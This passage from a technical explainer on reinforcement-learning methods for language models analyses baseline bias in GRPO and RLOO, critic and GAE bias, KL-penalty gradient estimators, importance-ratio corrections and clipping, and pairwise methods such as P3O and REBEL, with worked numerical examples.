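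With eight responses and a success rate of 0.1, the chance that all fail is $0.9^8\approx 0.430$, and the chance that all succeed is negligible. The expected mean of a mixed group is therefore $0.1/0.570\approx 0.176$, so the error averages about −0.076. Yang and colleagues also show that for success rates below $1/G$, the error is negative in every mixed group, because the group's mean is at least $1/G$. The average error never exceeds $1/G$ in magnitude, and it shrinks quickly as groups grow. At a success rate of 0.1, it is −0.023 for 16 responses and −0.0001 for 64.

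The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that training is biased. The trainer averages over all groups, including uniform ones, whose advantages are zero. In the example, 57% of groups have an average error of −0.076, and the 43% with no successes have an error of +0.1, because their failures get an advantage of 0 instead of −0.1. Weighted by frequency, these errors are −0.043 and +0.043, which cancel.

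The same happens if we look at passing and failing responses separately. A passing response has a true advantage of 0.9. Its estimated advantage in mixed groups averages 0.7875, which is 7/8 of 0.9, so the shortfall comes entirely from the harmless factor $(G-1)/G$. A failing response has a true advantage of −0.1. Its estimated advantage averages −0.168 in mixed groups and is 0 in uniform ones, so the overall average is −0.0875, again 7/8 of the true value.

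Yang and colleagues correctly write that leaving out uniform groups does not change the course of training. For the same reason, the error within mixed groups cannot distort the average gradient. They accept this in a later version of their paper, where the proof adds that the expected error is zero without the condition that the group is mixed, and the conclusion describes a "conditional estimation bias". The abstract of the first version had called the estimator inherently biased, without qualification.

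If the trainer discards uniform groups and samples replacements, whether the error matters depends on how it replaces them. If it keeps drawing new groups for the same prompt until one is mixed, the prompt's gradient is divided by the probability of a mixed group. At a success rate of 0.1 the weight rises from 0.875 to 1.54, and at 0.01 to more than 11. This changes the objective by giving hard prompts more weight, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues worry about. If the trainer uses a different prompt instead, a hard prompt contributes more each time its group is kept, but its groups are kept less often. These effects cancel, leaving only a factor common to all prompts.

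The table gives exact values for groups of eight.

| Success rate | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of groups that are mixed | 7.7% | 57.0% | 94.2% | 99.2% | 57.0% |
| Average mean of a mixed group | 0.129 | 0.176 | 0.318 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| Average error in a mixed group | −0.119 | −0.076 | −0.018 | 0 | 0.076 |
| Gradient weight, mean subtracted | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
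| Gradient weight, same prompt redrawn until mixed | 11.33 | 1.54 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.54 |
| Gradient weight, also divided by standard deviation, no redrawing | 2.61 | 2.33 | 1.96 | 1.86 | 2.33 |

#### The comparison with an oracle

Zhou and colleagues approach the group mean from statistics and reach a much more favourable verdict. Write $s_i$ for $\nabla\log\pi(y_i)$. The RLOO gradient multiplies each $s_i$ by the average of $r_i - r_j$ over the other responses. Each pair of responses therefore appears twice, once from either side, and combining the two appearances gives

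$$\hat g = \binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(s_i-s_j)(r_i-r_j)$$

This is a U-statistic, an average of one symmetric function over all pairs in a sample. A standard decomposition splits it into three uncorrelated parts: the true gradient, the noise of an oracle method that uses the policy's true mean reward on each prompt as the baseline, and the extra noise from estimating that mean. The variance of the oracle's noise falls as $1/G$ and that of the extra noise as $1/G^2$, so RLOO does about as well as the oracle in large groups. The proof assumes only that the reward is bounded, and it covers all groups, including uniform ones.

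The example with three replies shows how large a group has to be. For the gradient on the three logits, the total variance is:

| Responses per group | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 0.410 | 0.205 | 0.102 | 0.051 | 0.0128 |
| Leave-one-out baseline | 0.412 | 0.110 | 0.041 | 0.018 | 0.0040 |
| Oracle baseline | 0.124 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.0039 |

With two responses, the leave-one-out baseline is no better here than using no baseline, because a single other reward is too noisy an estimate of the mean. With eight responses, its variance is a third above the oracle's, and with 64 it is 4% above. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern on 500 arithmetic questions with small Qwen2.5 models. The group estimate was close to the oracle's at eight responses and nearly indistinguishable from it at 32 or 64.

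In a batch of fixed size, larger groups mean fewer prompts, so an intermediate group size works best. When Zhou and colleagues fixed the budget at 1,024 responses per step on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 32 responses per prompt usually gave the highest accuracy. Most of the differences were not statistically significant over five runs.

#### What the HA-DW correction does

Yang and colleagues propose to repair the error with history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting (HA-DW). The method keeps a running estimate $C$ of the policy's overall success rate, updated after every batch. It counts a prompt as hard if its group mean is below $C$ and as easy if it is above. Each advantage is then multiplied by

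$$\Phi_i = \lambda\,\exp\big(\pm|\hat p - C|\big)$$

The sign is positive for correct responses to hard prompts and incorrect responses to easy ones, and negative otherwise. With $C=0.5$, $\lambda=1.3$ and one correct response out of eight, the correct response's advantage is multiplied by 1.89 and each incorrect one's by 0.89.

Yang and colleagues added HA-DW to GRPO and two of its variants, GSPO and DAPO, on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose in all nine combinations, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. For Qwen3-4B with GRPO, the average rose from 46.5% to 48.7%. Over five runs of that configuration, accuracy on each benchmark improved by 1.4 to 3.2 points, more than chance would explain. HA-DW also lengthens responses somewhat, but average accuracy still reached 48.0% with the same total number of generated tokens.

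It is much less clear that the gains come from removing a bias. The paper's table of settings lists filtering as off for every method, so the trainer presumably did not resample groups, and in that case the error cancels. The paper's comparison of group sizes also casts doubt on this explanation. Going from eight responses to 16 cuts the error at a success rate of 0.1 by more than two thirds, yet it raised the average score by only half a point, while HA-DW with eight responses raised it by 2.2. The effect of $\lambda$ is also hard to explain. It multiplies all advantages equally, so with an Adam-type optimiser and no KL penalty it should hardly matter, but the whole gain disappeared at $\lambda=0.5$.

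They also offer a direct check on real prompts, but it is weak. From two datasets they picked 200 prompts on which Qwen3-4B got exactly one of eight responses right, or exactly one wrong, and sampled each prompt 128 times. The rare result proved rarer than one in eight, as their account predicts, for only 72 of the 200 prompts. The theorem averages over groups for a fixed prompt, whereas the check looks across prompts for a fixed group result, so the two don't contradict each other. But a lone success in eight is poor evidence that its advantage is too small.

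A more likely explanation is that HA-DW changes the objective by giving more weight to successes on hard prompts, which seems to help on these benchmarks. On MATH500, the improvement was concentrated in the two highest difficulty levels, where it reached 3.4 points. SignBalance does roughly the reverse by stopping rare successes from counting extra, yet Wang and colleagues also report gains. Both results could hold if the value of a rare success depends on how reliable the verifier is. An experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this. When they flipped the rewards of some hard prompts at random, HA-DW's lead over GRPO shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6.

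### From pass/fail rewards to preference scores

Nearly all of these experiments computed rewards with a program that checks answers, whereas a reward model fitted to human comparisons gives a continuous score. The factor $(G-1)/G$, the length effect and the U-statistic result carry over unchanged to continuous scores, but the arcsine formula and the theorem on mixed groups do not.

With continuous scores, two responses almost never receive exactly the same reward, so practically no groups are left out for being uniform, and the error of the group mean averages zero. Yang and colleagues extend their analysis to continuous rewards by assuming that the policy learns only from groups whose rewards differ by more than some threshold. The bias vanishes when that threshold is zero, but it could return if a trainer discarded groups with nearly equal scores or if a judge gave coarse grades that often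 tie.

Dividing by the standard deviation still changes the objective, and with a reward model it can also amplify noise. Suppose four responses score 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. GRPO gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if they had scored 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the reward model is accurate only to within a few tenths, the differences in the first group are noise, but the policy learns from them as strongly as from those in the second. The division also means that doubling every reward changes nothing, so the choice of $\beta$ no longer depends on the overall scale of the reward model. This is convenient, but it discards information about the absolute size of the gaps between rewards.

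The overconfidence arises when a single random outcome determines the rewards of a whole group. A fixed reward model has no such randomness, but a team might use GRPO to train a judge that predicts which of two responses people will prefer, and score each prediction against one person's label. Labellers often disagree, so the judge would probably become overconfident, as the gene forecaster did.

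Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoRPO* that, with graded scores, a wrong answer gets a positive advantage whenever it scores above its group's mean. If correct answers score above 0 and four failed attempts score −2, −2, −2 and −1, the group mean is −1.75 and the last attempt gets +0.75. Their method, correctness-relative policy optimisation (CoRPO), keeps the baseline at or above a minimum score for correctness. With that minimum at 0, all four advantages become negative. They trained Qwen3-8B to grade solutions to programming and mathematics problems, and report that CoRPO transferred better than GRPO from either field to the other.

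If the policy's true mean reward is −1.75, though, a response that scores −1 is better than average. Its positive advantage is then correct, and maximising expected reward means making the response more likely. Garg and colleagues note that the group mean is right on average. Where the minimum applies to every group, their baseline is a constant, which cannot change the average gradient beyond the usual factor. In that case, any benefit must come from how noise affects training over a finite number of updates.

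CoRPO also needs a score that separates correct responses from incorrect ones. Reward models trained on comparisons have no such score, because their zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. Subtracting the group mean removes this offset, so the group mean is a natural baseline for preference rewards.

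## What else biases the update in PPO-style training?

Using the group mean as the baseline doesn't change the direction of the average update, but the critic, the KL penalty, and the use of responses from a slightly different policy can change it.

### The critic

Schulman and colleagues showed that GAE lets the critic's errors into the gradient when $\lambda$ is below 1. To see how, take a response of $T$ tokens whose only reward, $R$, comes at the last token. Collecting the terms of the GAE sum gives the first token's advantage:

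$$\hat A_1 = \lambda^{T-1}R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=2}^{T}\lambda^{k-2}\,V(s_k) - V(s_1)$$

The final term, $V(s_1)$, is a baseline, so an error in it cancels on average. The predictions inside the sum depend on the tokens the policy chose, so their errors don't cancel. Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes these predictions from the sum.

Suppose a prompt has two possible replies. One is four tokens long and earns a reward of 1, and the other is a single token and earns 0.8. The policy picks the first token of each reply with probability 0.5, and any tokens after that are certain. The true advantages of the two first tokens are therefore 0.1 and −0.1. Training has just begun, and the critic wrongly predicts 0 everywhere.

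| | Four-token reply | One-token reply | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True advantage | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.857 | 0.8 | 0.057 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.125 | 0.8 | −0.675 |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Only the gap between the two advantages affects the average gradient. At $\lambda = 1$ both advantages are much too high, but the gap is correct. At $\lambda = 0.95$ most of the gap disappears, and if the longer reply had six tokens instead of four, training would favour the shorter reply, which is worse. An accurate critic would give advantages of 0.1 and −0.1 at every $\lambda$.

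The problem gets much worse as responses get longer. In a response of 1,000 tokens, $\lambda = 0.95$ multiplies the reward by less than $10^{-22}$ before it reaches the first token, so the update for that token depends almost entirely on the critic.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes this failure in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics. The model's solutions quickly became shorter and its accuracy fell. Practitioners usually initialise the critic from a reward model, as InstructGPT did. But a reward model learns to score finished responses, and it gives lower scores to text that breaks off early. Yuan and colleagues blame the large positive advantages that early tokens receive as a result. However, an offset shared by every possible token at one position would cancel like any baseline. A more likely cause is the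 one in the example, where stopping earns the real reward while continuing earns mostly the critic's low prediction.

Their remedy is to pretrain the critic on responses from the frozen starting policy and to use separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. The critic learns with $\lambda = 1$, so its target is the actual reward, while the policy uses a lower value. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, ordinary PPO solved 5.6% at the first attempt. Pretraining the critic but using one $\lambda$ for both networks raised this to 29.4%, and making both changes raised it to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. The score also depended on how long the critic was pretrained. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, it was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

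Yuan and colleagues also argue that any value function can be used in the policy's advantage without adding bias, but this is true only at $\lambda = 1$. They correctly drop $V(s_t)$ as a baseline but leave the later value predictions in the advantage. *VAPO* (2025) adopts both parts of the remedy.

#### How good are the critics?

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested how well a critic predicts a model's chance of reaching a correct answer. To estimate that chance, they stopped a 7-billion-parameter model partway through its solutions to MATH problems, sampled 256 continuations from each point and took the share that ended correctly. The critic's prediction fell within 0.05 of that share only 65% of the time, even late in training. For most of the run, it was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Its errors also grew towards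 the end of a solution, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data more closely.

Kazemnejad and colleagues' critics looked well trained by the usual measure, with explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9. Explained variance is one minus the variance of $R - V$ divided by the variance of $R$, so a perfect critic scores 1 and a constant prediction scores 0. A critic can get a high score by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which a group mean also does, without identifying which step of a solution helped.

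Because the PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, these critics left the gradient unbiased but reduced its noise less than a good critic would. VinePPO replaces the critic with sampling. At each reasoning step, it generates nine continuations and uses their average reward as the value. Because the continuations are independent draws from the current policy, the gradient is unbiased even with a single continuation. Each training step takes up to five times as long as in PPO for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and up to twice as long for one with 7 billion, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds of the time with the larger.

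Giving the critic more information takes less compute. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives the critic the reference answer, or the other responses in the group and their rewards, while hiding these from the policy. With $\lambda = 1$ this adds no bias, since none of the extra information depends on the token being scored. In all four comparisons, which used a 4-billion-parameter model, the critic with the extra information led to higher training reward than an ordinary one. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the critic had the solved grid and could evaluate a move without solving the puzzle.

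The same paper mixes a critic's prediction with the leave-one-out mean, using the weight that best predicted rewards in earlier batches. Fitting the weight on the current batch would let a response influence its own baseline. The mixture starts with all the weight on the leave-one-out mean, which protects the policy while the critic is still inaccurate. *EVPO* (2026) instead uses explained variance to decide whether to use the critic at all.

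### The KL penalty

The second source of bias is easy to miss, because it comes from differentiating a formula that is itself correct. Training has to estimate the KL divergence from samples. Write $u = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a response drawn from the policy. Three estimators are common, under names that go back to a blog post by John Schulman:

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

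The average of $k_1$ is the KL divergence by definition. The average of $u$ is 1, so $k_3$ has the same average as $k_1$. $k_3$ is also never negative and usually less noisy. The average of $k_2$ is close to the divergence only when the policies are similar. In the example with the student's email, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ has probabilities 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

| | Curt | Plain | Polite | Average | Variance |
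|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | −1.027 | −0.027 | 0.973 | 0.323 | 0.59 |
| $k_2$ | 0.528 | 0.000 | 0.473 | 0.345 | 0.05 |
| $k_3$ | 0.766 | 0.000 | 0.351 | 0.323 | 0.07 |

On these figures $k_3$ looks like the best choice, since it is unbiased and has about a ninth of the variance of $k_1$. But training needs the gradient of the divergence, and the policy affects an average in two ways, through the estimator's value and through which responses come up. The product rule gives a term for each:

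$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k\,\nabla\log\pi(y)]$$

Adding the estimator to the loss and letting the software differentiate it yields only the first term. Subtracting it from the reward, as InstructGPT did, yields only the second. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out what the loss version does to each estimator:

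- For $k_1$, the first term is $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi]$, which is zero. In the loss, $k_1$ therefore adds noise and no penalty, while in the reward it gives the exact gradient.
- For $k_2$, the first term is $\mathbb{E}[k_1\nabla\log\pi]$, which is the exact gradient of the KL divergence, even though the average of $k_2$ is wrong.
- For $k_3$, the first term is $-\mathbb{E}[u\,\nabla\log\pi]$, which equals the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$, the divergence in the opposite direction.

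The penalty from $k_3$ is somewhat arbitrary. Multiplying its $u - 1$ term by any constant leaves the estimator's average unchanged, but when the estimator is used in the loss, its average gradient is proportional to that constant. If the constant is zero, the estimator is $k_1$ and the penalty vanishes.

The next table gives the average push on each reply's logit, again at $\beta = 1$.

| Penalty | Curt | Plain | Polite |
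|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ($k_1$ in the reward or $k_2$ in the loss) | 0.242 | 0.102 | −0.344 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.321 | 0.008 | −0.329 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.079 | 0.094 | −0.015 |

With $k_3$ in the loss, as in the original GRPO, the policy moves back towards the reference but settles at a different optimum, with probabilities 0.212, 0.222 and 0.566. The difference grows as the penalty weakens. At $\beta = 0.1$, the two worse replies have a combined probability below 0.01% under the exact penalty, but about 5% with $k_3$ in the loss.

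The last row is more worrying because subtracting $k_3$ from the reward makes the curt reply even rarer, when a KL penalty should make it more common again. The reply's probability has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.179, and $k_3$ is largest for responses that the policy has made much rarer.

Language model training code usually applies $k_2$ or $k_3$ to each token separately and adds up the results. This misses each token's effect on the divergence of later tokens, so even $k_2$ gives only part of the gradient. PPO's per-token penalties don't have this problem at $\lambda = 1$, because each token's advantage includes all later penalties. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) adds that the gradient of $k_2$ becomes biased once the samples come from an older policy.

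#### Does it matter in practice?

Tang and Munos found that the effect of using $k_3$ in the loss depends on how far the policy moves. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with $\beta = 0.001$, $k_3$ in the loss and the correct gradient gave nearly the same reward for a given KL divergence, because the two directions of the divergence are almost equal when the policies are close. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. In that experiment, $k_3$ in the loss made little progress, the correct gradient for each token did better, and the gradient for the whole response did best.

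*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) reports a broader comparison, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with leave-one-out baselines, five responses per prompt and $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. Putting $k_3$ in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$, consistent with the table above. With $k_1$ in the loss, some runs became unstable, and the stable Qwen runs performed much like runs with no penalty.

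Only $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss were reliably stable, and $k_1$ in the reward scored higher. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's accuracy was 6.2% higher in relative terms on two mathematics benchmarks and 19.1% higher on university physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama gained more in mathematics (15.9% on average) than on the science questions (3.7%).

By the product rule, putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss restores both terms of the gradient, so the gradient should be correct even for $k_3$. Shah and colleagues tried this with Qwen at $\beta = 0.1$, and every version with a correct gradient beat using $k_3$ only in the loss.

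These results are good evidence for using $k_1$ in the reward, but the size of the gain is less certain because the same $\beta$ does not impose the same constraint in each version. Accuracy generally rose as $\beta$ fell, and $k_3$ in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference when measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$, so a tighter constraint may explain some of its lower accuracy. The rewards also came from checking answers, and in a further test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, training without any penalty worked best. A reward model fitted to human comparisons is easier to exploit, so a working penalty matters more there.

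### Samples from another policy

After the first gradient step on a batch, PPO's samples come from an older policy. Large training runs often go further and generate new responses while the policy is still learning from earlier ones. The exact correction weights a whole response by how much more probable it has become:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t$$

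PPO instead weights each token by its own $\rho_t$. This corrects for that token but not for the earlier or later ones, which also came from the old policy. Suppose a two-token response earns a reward of 1 only if both tokens are right. The old policy got each token right 50% of the time, and the new one gets each right 60% of the time. The true gradient on each token's logit is $0.6\times0.6\times0.4 = 0.144$. Token-level ratios give 0.12, because the other token is still right at the old policy's 50% rate. Weighting by the ratio for the whole response gives the correct 0.144.

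The exact ratio can have high variance. Suppose each token's ratio is either 0.9 or 1.1, independently and with equal probability. One ratio has a variance of 0.01, but the product over 1,000 tokens has a variance of about 21,000, so a few responses would dominate every batch. GSPO, one of the GRPO variants that Yang and colleagues tested, uses the geometric mean of a response's token ratios, which is far more stable but no longer the exact correction.

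#### Clipping

Clipping adds a bias of its own. In the example of the three replies, the first step of size 1 leaves the curt, plain and polite replies with ratios of 0.75, 1.16 and 1.38. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a second step on the same batch gets nothing from the curt or the polite reply, since both are past the limits. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the average gradients are:

| | Curt | Plain | Polite |
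|---|---|---|---|
| Without clipping | −0.338 | 0.035 | 0.303 |
| With clipping | −0.039 | 0.068 | −0.029 |

Clipping makes the update much smaller, as intended, but the update also lowers the probability of the polite reply, which is the best one. This happens because only the plain reply still has a gradient, and raising its probability takes some away from the polite reply. Smaller steps and fewer passes over each batch reduce this bias because fewer ratios reach the clipping limits.

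#### Different software for sampling and training

Even a fresh batch doesn't come from exactly the policy under training, because large systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. As *Beyond Precision* (2026) explains, the two programs add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. The same weights therefore give slightly different probabilities, and these differences add up over a long response.

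The natural remedy is again a ratio, this time the training program's probability divided by the sampling program's. Truncated importance sampling caps the ratio, while masked importance sampling drops terms whose ratios are too extreme. Both introduce some bias but greatly reduce variance. In experiments reported in *Beyond Precision*, such corrections sometimes only delayed a collapse, and the paper proposes changing the learning-rate schedule instead.

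*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes capping the shift in a token's log-odds instead of the ratio. The mismatch acts roughly as such a shift, and the size of the shift depends much less on the token's probability than the ratio does. A shift of 0.5 turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.937, a ratio of 1.04, but turns 0.01 into 0.0164, a ratio of 1.64. A single cap on the ratio therefore mostly affects unlikely tokens, while a cap on the shift limits the ratio more tightly for likely tokens and more loosely for unlikely ones. On three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and are especially prone to large shifts, this method had the highest average score over five benchmarks among those compared. The method caps shifts in only one direction, and capping them in the other direction as well lowered accuracy.

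A working KL penalty also helps with old samples. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles, using samples from much older versions of the policy. With $\beta = 0.005$, both $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss kept training stable, while runs without a penalty became unstable. None of the estimators gives an exactly correct gradient here, because the samples no longer come from the current policy.

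### When is a small bias worth it?

The expected squared error of a gradient estimate from $N$ responses is roughly $b^2 + v/N$, where $b$ is the bias and $v$ is the variance of a one-response estimate. Adding responses shrinks only the variance term. Suppose an unbiased method has $v = 1$, while a biased one has $v = 0.25$ and $b = 0.05$. The biased method is more accurate only for batches of fewer than 300 responses. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) finds this kind of crossover between PPO and GRPO, with critics most useful when batches are small.

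The best-documented case of a useful bias is a $\lambda$ slightly below 1. Yuan and colleagues kept the critic's own $\lambda$ at 1 and varied the policy's:

| Policy's $\lambda$ | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, first attempt (%) | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |

In a response of several thousand tokens, even a $\lambda$ of 0.99 leaves the early tokens almost wholly dependent on the critic, so these gains came from relying on a pretrained critic. Venkatraman and colleagues pretrained theirs for only 20 steps and used a much milder 0.999888, which preserves 40% of the final reward's weight across 8,192 tokens. This clearly beat 1.0 on a mixture of reasoning tasks. Kazemnejad and colleagues, whose critic could barely rank the next steps, searched between 0.95 and 1, and 1 worked best. The models and response lengths differ too much for a clean comparison, but the results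 fit the theory that the bias from $\lambda$ is only as large as the critic's errors.

Better critics should therefore make lower values of $\lambda$ safer. *S3AC* (2026) pretrained critics for a 35-billion-parameter model on responses from policies of different strengths, not only from the starting policy. These critics were more accurate early in training, and the policy learned faster and reached a higher final score.

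The bias from capping importance ratios is also acceptable, because the exact ratio is unusable over long responses. Using $k_3$ in the loss is harder to justify. It estimates the divergence with low variance, but its gradient is incorrect, and using $k_1$ in the reward instead requires only the same two log-probabilities.

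## Why do some methods learn from differences between responses?

Comparisons determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt, and the optimal policy doesn't depend on that constant. The constant also cancels out if a training method uses only differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that PPO, by contrast, can make different updates for two reward models that encode identical preferences.

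PPO relies on the critic to remove any constant added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt. Suppose the reward model adds 2 to the reward for every reply to the student's email, but the critic still predicts the old mean of 0.7. At $\lambda = 1$, the gradient estimate is still correct on average, but the variance of a one-sample estimate rises from 0.25 to 3.5.

At lower values of $\lambda$, the constant can even change which reply training favours. In the earlier example, a four-token reply had a reward of 1 and a one-token reply had a reward of 0.8. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and a critic that predicted 0 everywhere, the advantage of the longer reply's first token was 0.057 higher than the shorter reply's advantage. If we add 1 to both rewards, the first token of the longer reply gets an advantage of $0.857\times2 \approx 1.715$ and the shorter reply gets 1.8, so training favours the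 worse reply.

A critic can learn the constants, so the problem should shrink during training. The theorem also assumes that both runs start from the same critic. InstructGPT's critic started from the reward model, which already contains the constants, so the effect was probably smaller there than in these examples.

### The pairwise gradient

To remove the constant without a critic, take the policy gradient with the mean reward as the baseline, and estimate that mean from a second, independent response $y'$:

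$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

Both responses come from the same distribution, so swapping their names changes nothing. Averaging the two versions gives

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\tfrac12\,\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y)-\nabla\log\pi(y')\big)\Big]$$

The expression in the brackets is the leave-one-out estimator for a group of two, and RLOO averages it over all pairs in a larger group. The constant therefore has no effect on RLOO or GRPO either.

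In the three-reply example, a pair with one polite and one curt reply raises the polite logit by 1, lowers the curt logit by 1 and leaves the plain logit unchanged. A pair with a reward gap of 1 raises the better reply's logit by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5. The policy draws polite and curt together 20% of the time, plain and curt 30%, and polite and plain 12%. The other 38% of pairs contain the same reply twice and leave the logits unchanged. On average, the polite logit therefore rises by $0.2\times1 + 0.12\times0.5 = 0.26$, which equals the exact gradient from before.

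Wu and colleagues turn this gradient into an algorithm called P3O, which works as follows:

1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current policy and score both.
2. Multiply the pair's update by the importance ratios of both whole responses, so that several gradient steps can use the same batch.
3. Clip, either each response's ratio separately, as in PPO, or the pair jointly. Joint clipping stops the update once $\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi(y')\big)$ has moved more than $\epsilon$ in the rewarded direction.

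Under PPO's clip, a second step lowered the probability of the polite reply, and joint clipping avoids this. In that example, the first step moves the log-ratio by 0.61 for polite against curt, 0.44 for plain against curt and 0.17 for polite against plain. With a limit of 0.2, only the last pair still has a gradient, and it raises the probability of the polite reply. The importance ratios remain a weakness, because the ratio for one long response already has very high variance and P3O multiplies two of them.

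Wu and colleagues tested P3O on summarizing Reddit posts and on Anthropic's dialogue data about helpfulness and harmlessness, with policies of 1 and 6 billion parameters. On the dialogues, P3O got more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, and GPT-4 preferred its responses to PPO's 57.0% of the time. They also ran DPO online, with the reward model labelling fresh pairs. Online DPO reached a slightly higher reward than P3O but moved further from the reference policy. It won 49.5% of comparisons with P3O when the reward model judged them, but only 45.4% when GPT-4 did.

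These 2023 results favour P3O, but they don't show that ignoring the constant helped. P3O also drops the critic, treats a whole response as one action and clips differently, and any of these could explain the gain over PPO. RLOO shares the first two features, but Wu and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

### Fitting differences by regression

At the optimal policy, the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt differ by exactly as much as their rewards. DPO applies this to labelled pairs. If a reward model provides scores, training can instead fit one difference to the other by least squares:

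$$L = \left(r(y)-r(y') - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\right)^2$$

This looks like supervised learning, but it is closely related to the policy gradient. Write $\tilde r = r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the penalised reward, so that the loss is $(\tilde r(y)-\tilde r(y'))^2$. With the samples held fixed,

$$-\nabla L = 2\beta\,\big(\tilde r(y)-\tilde r(y')\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y)-\nabla\log\pi(y')\big)$$

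On fresh samples this is the pairwise policy gradient of the KL-regularised objective, multiplied by $4\beta$. On old samples, a policy gradient needs importance ratios to stay correct, whereas the regression has its minimum at $\pi^*$ whichever policy produced the responses. The samples must still cover the responses that matter. If the data contained only curt and plain replies, the fit would determine the ratio of their probabilities but not the probability of the polite reply.

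#### Contrastive policy gradient and REBEL

Contrastive policy gradient (2024) uses this gradient with log-ratios measured against the fixed reference policy, so it can learn from old samples without importance ratios. It needs no critic and treats the whole response as one action. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the method to train on discrete ratings from a language model judge. The paper lists faster convergence than DPO and less sensitivity to settings than PPO among its reasons for this choice, but does not present them as its own findings.

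Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, measure the log-ratios against the policy from the previous round, $\pi_t$, and replace $\beta$ with $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ sets the step size:

$$L = \left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\right] - \big[r(y)-r(y')\big]\right)^2$$

At the start of a round, both log-ratios are zero, so the first step on fresh pairs follows the pairwise policy gradient. As the log-ratios approach their target, the error and the update both shrink, which limits the size of the step without clipping. One response in each pair comes from the current policy, and the other may come from the same policy or an existing dataset.

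If the fit is exact, each round multiplies the policy by $e^{\eta r}$ and renormalises. With $\eta = 1$, one round changes the probabilities of the three replies from their reference values to 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, the regularised optimum for $\beta = 1$. A second round would overshoot it, giving 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801. The policy stops at the optimum only if the reward includes the KL penalty against the original reference policy.

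Gao and colleagues also show that REBEL becomes the natural policy gradient when it takes one step of the Gauss–Newton method, a standard algorithm for least squares. The natural policy gradient, an older method, measures the size of a step by how much the policy's distribution changes, but it requires inverting a matrix far too large for a language model. REBEL avoids the inversion by using ordinary gradient steps.

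In the REBEL paper's experiments, REBEL beat PPO, DPO, REINFORCE and RLOO at summarising Reddit posts, with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. In image generation, it learned faster than PPO but ended with similar performance. The win over RLOO is more informative than the other results because RLOO, like REBEL, ignores the constant and has no critic.

#### Regression on advantages

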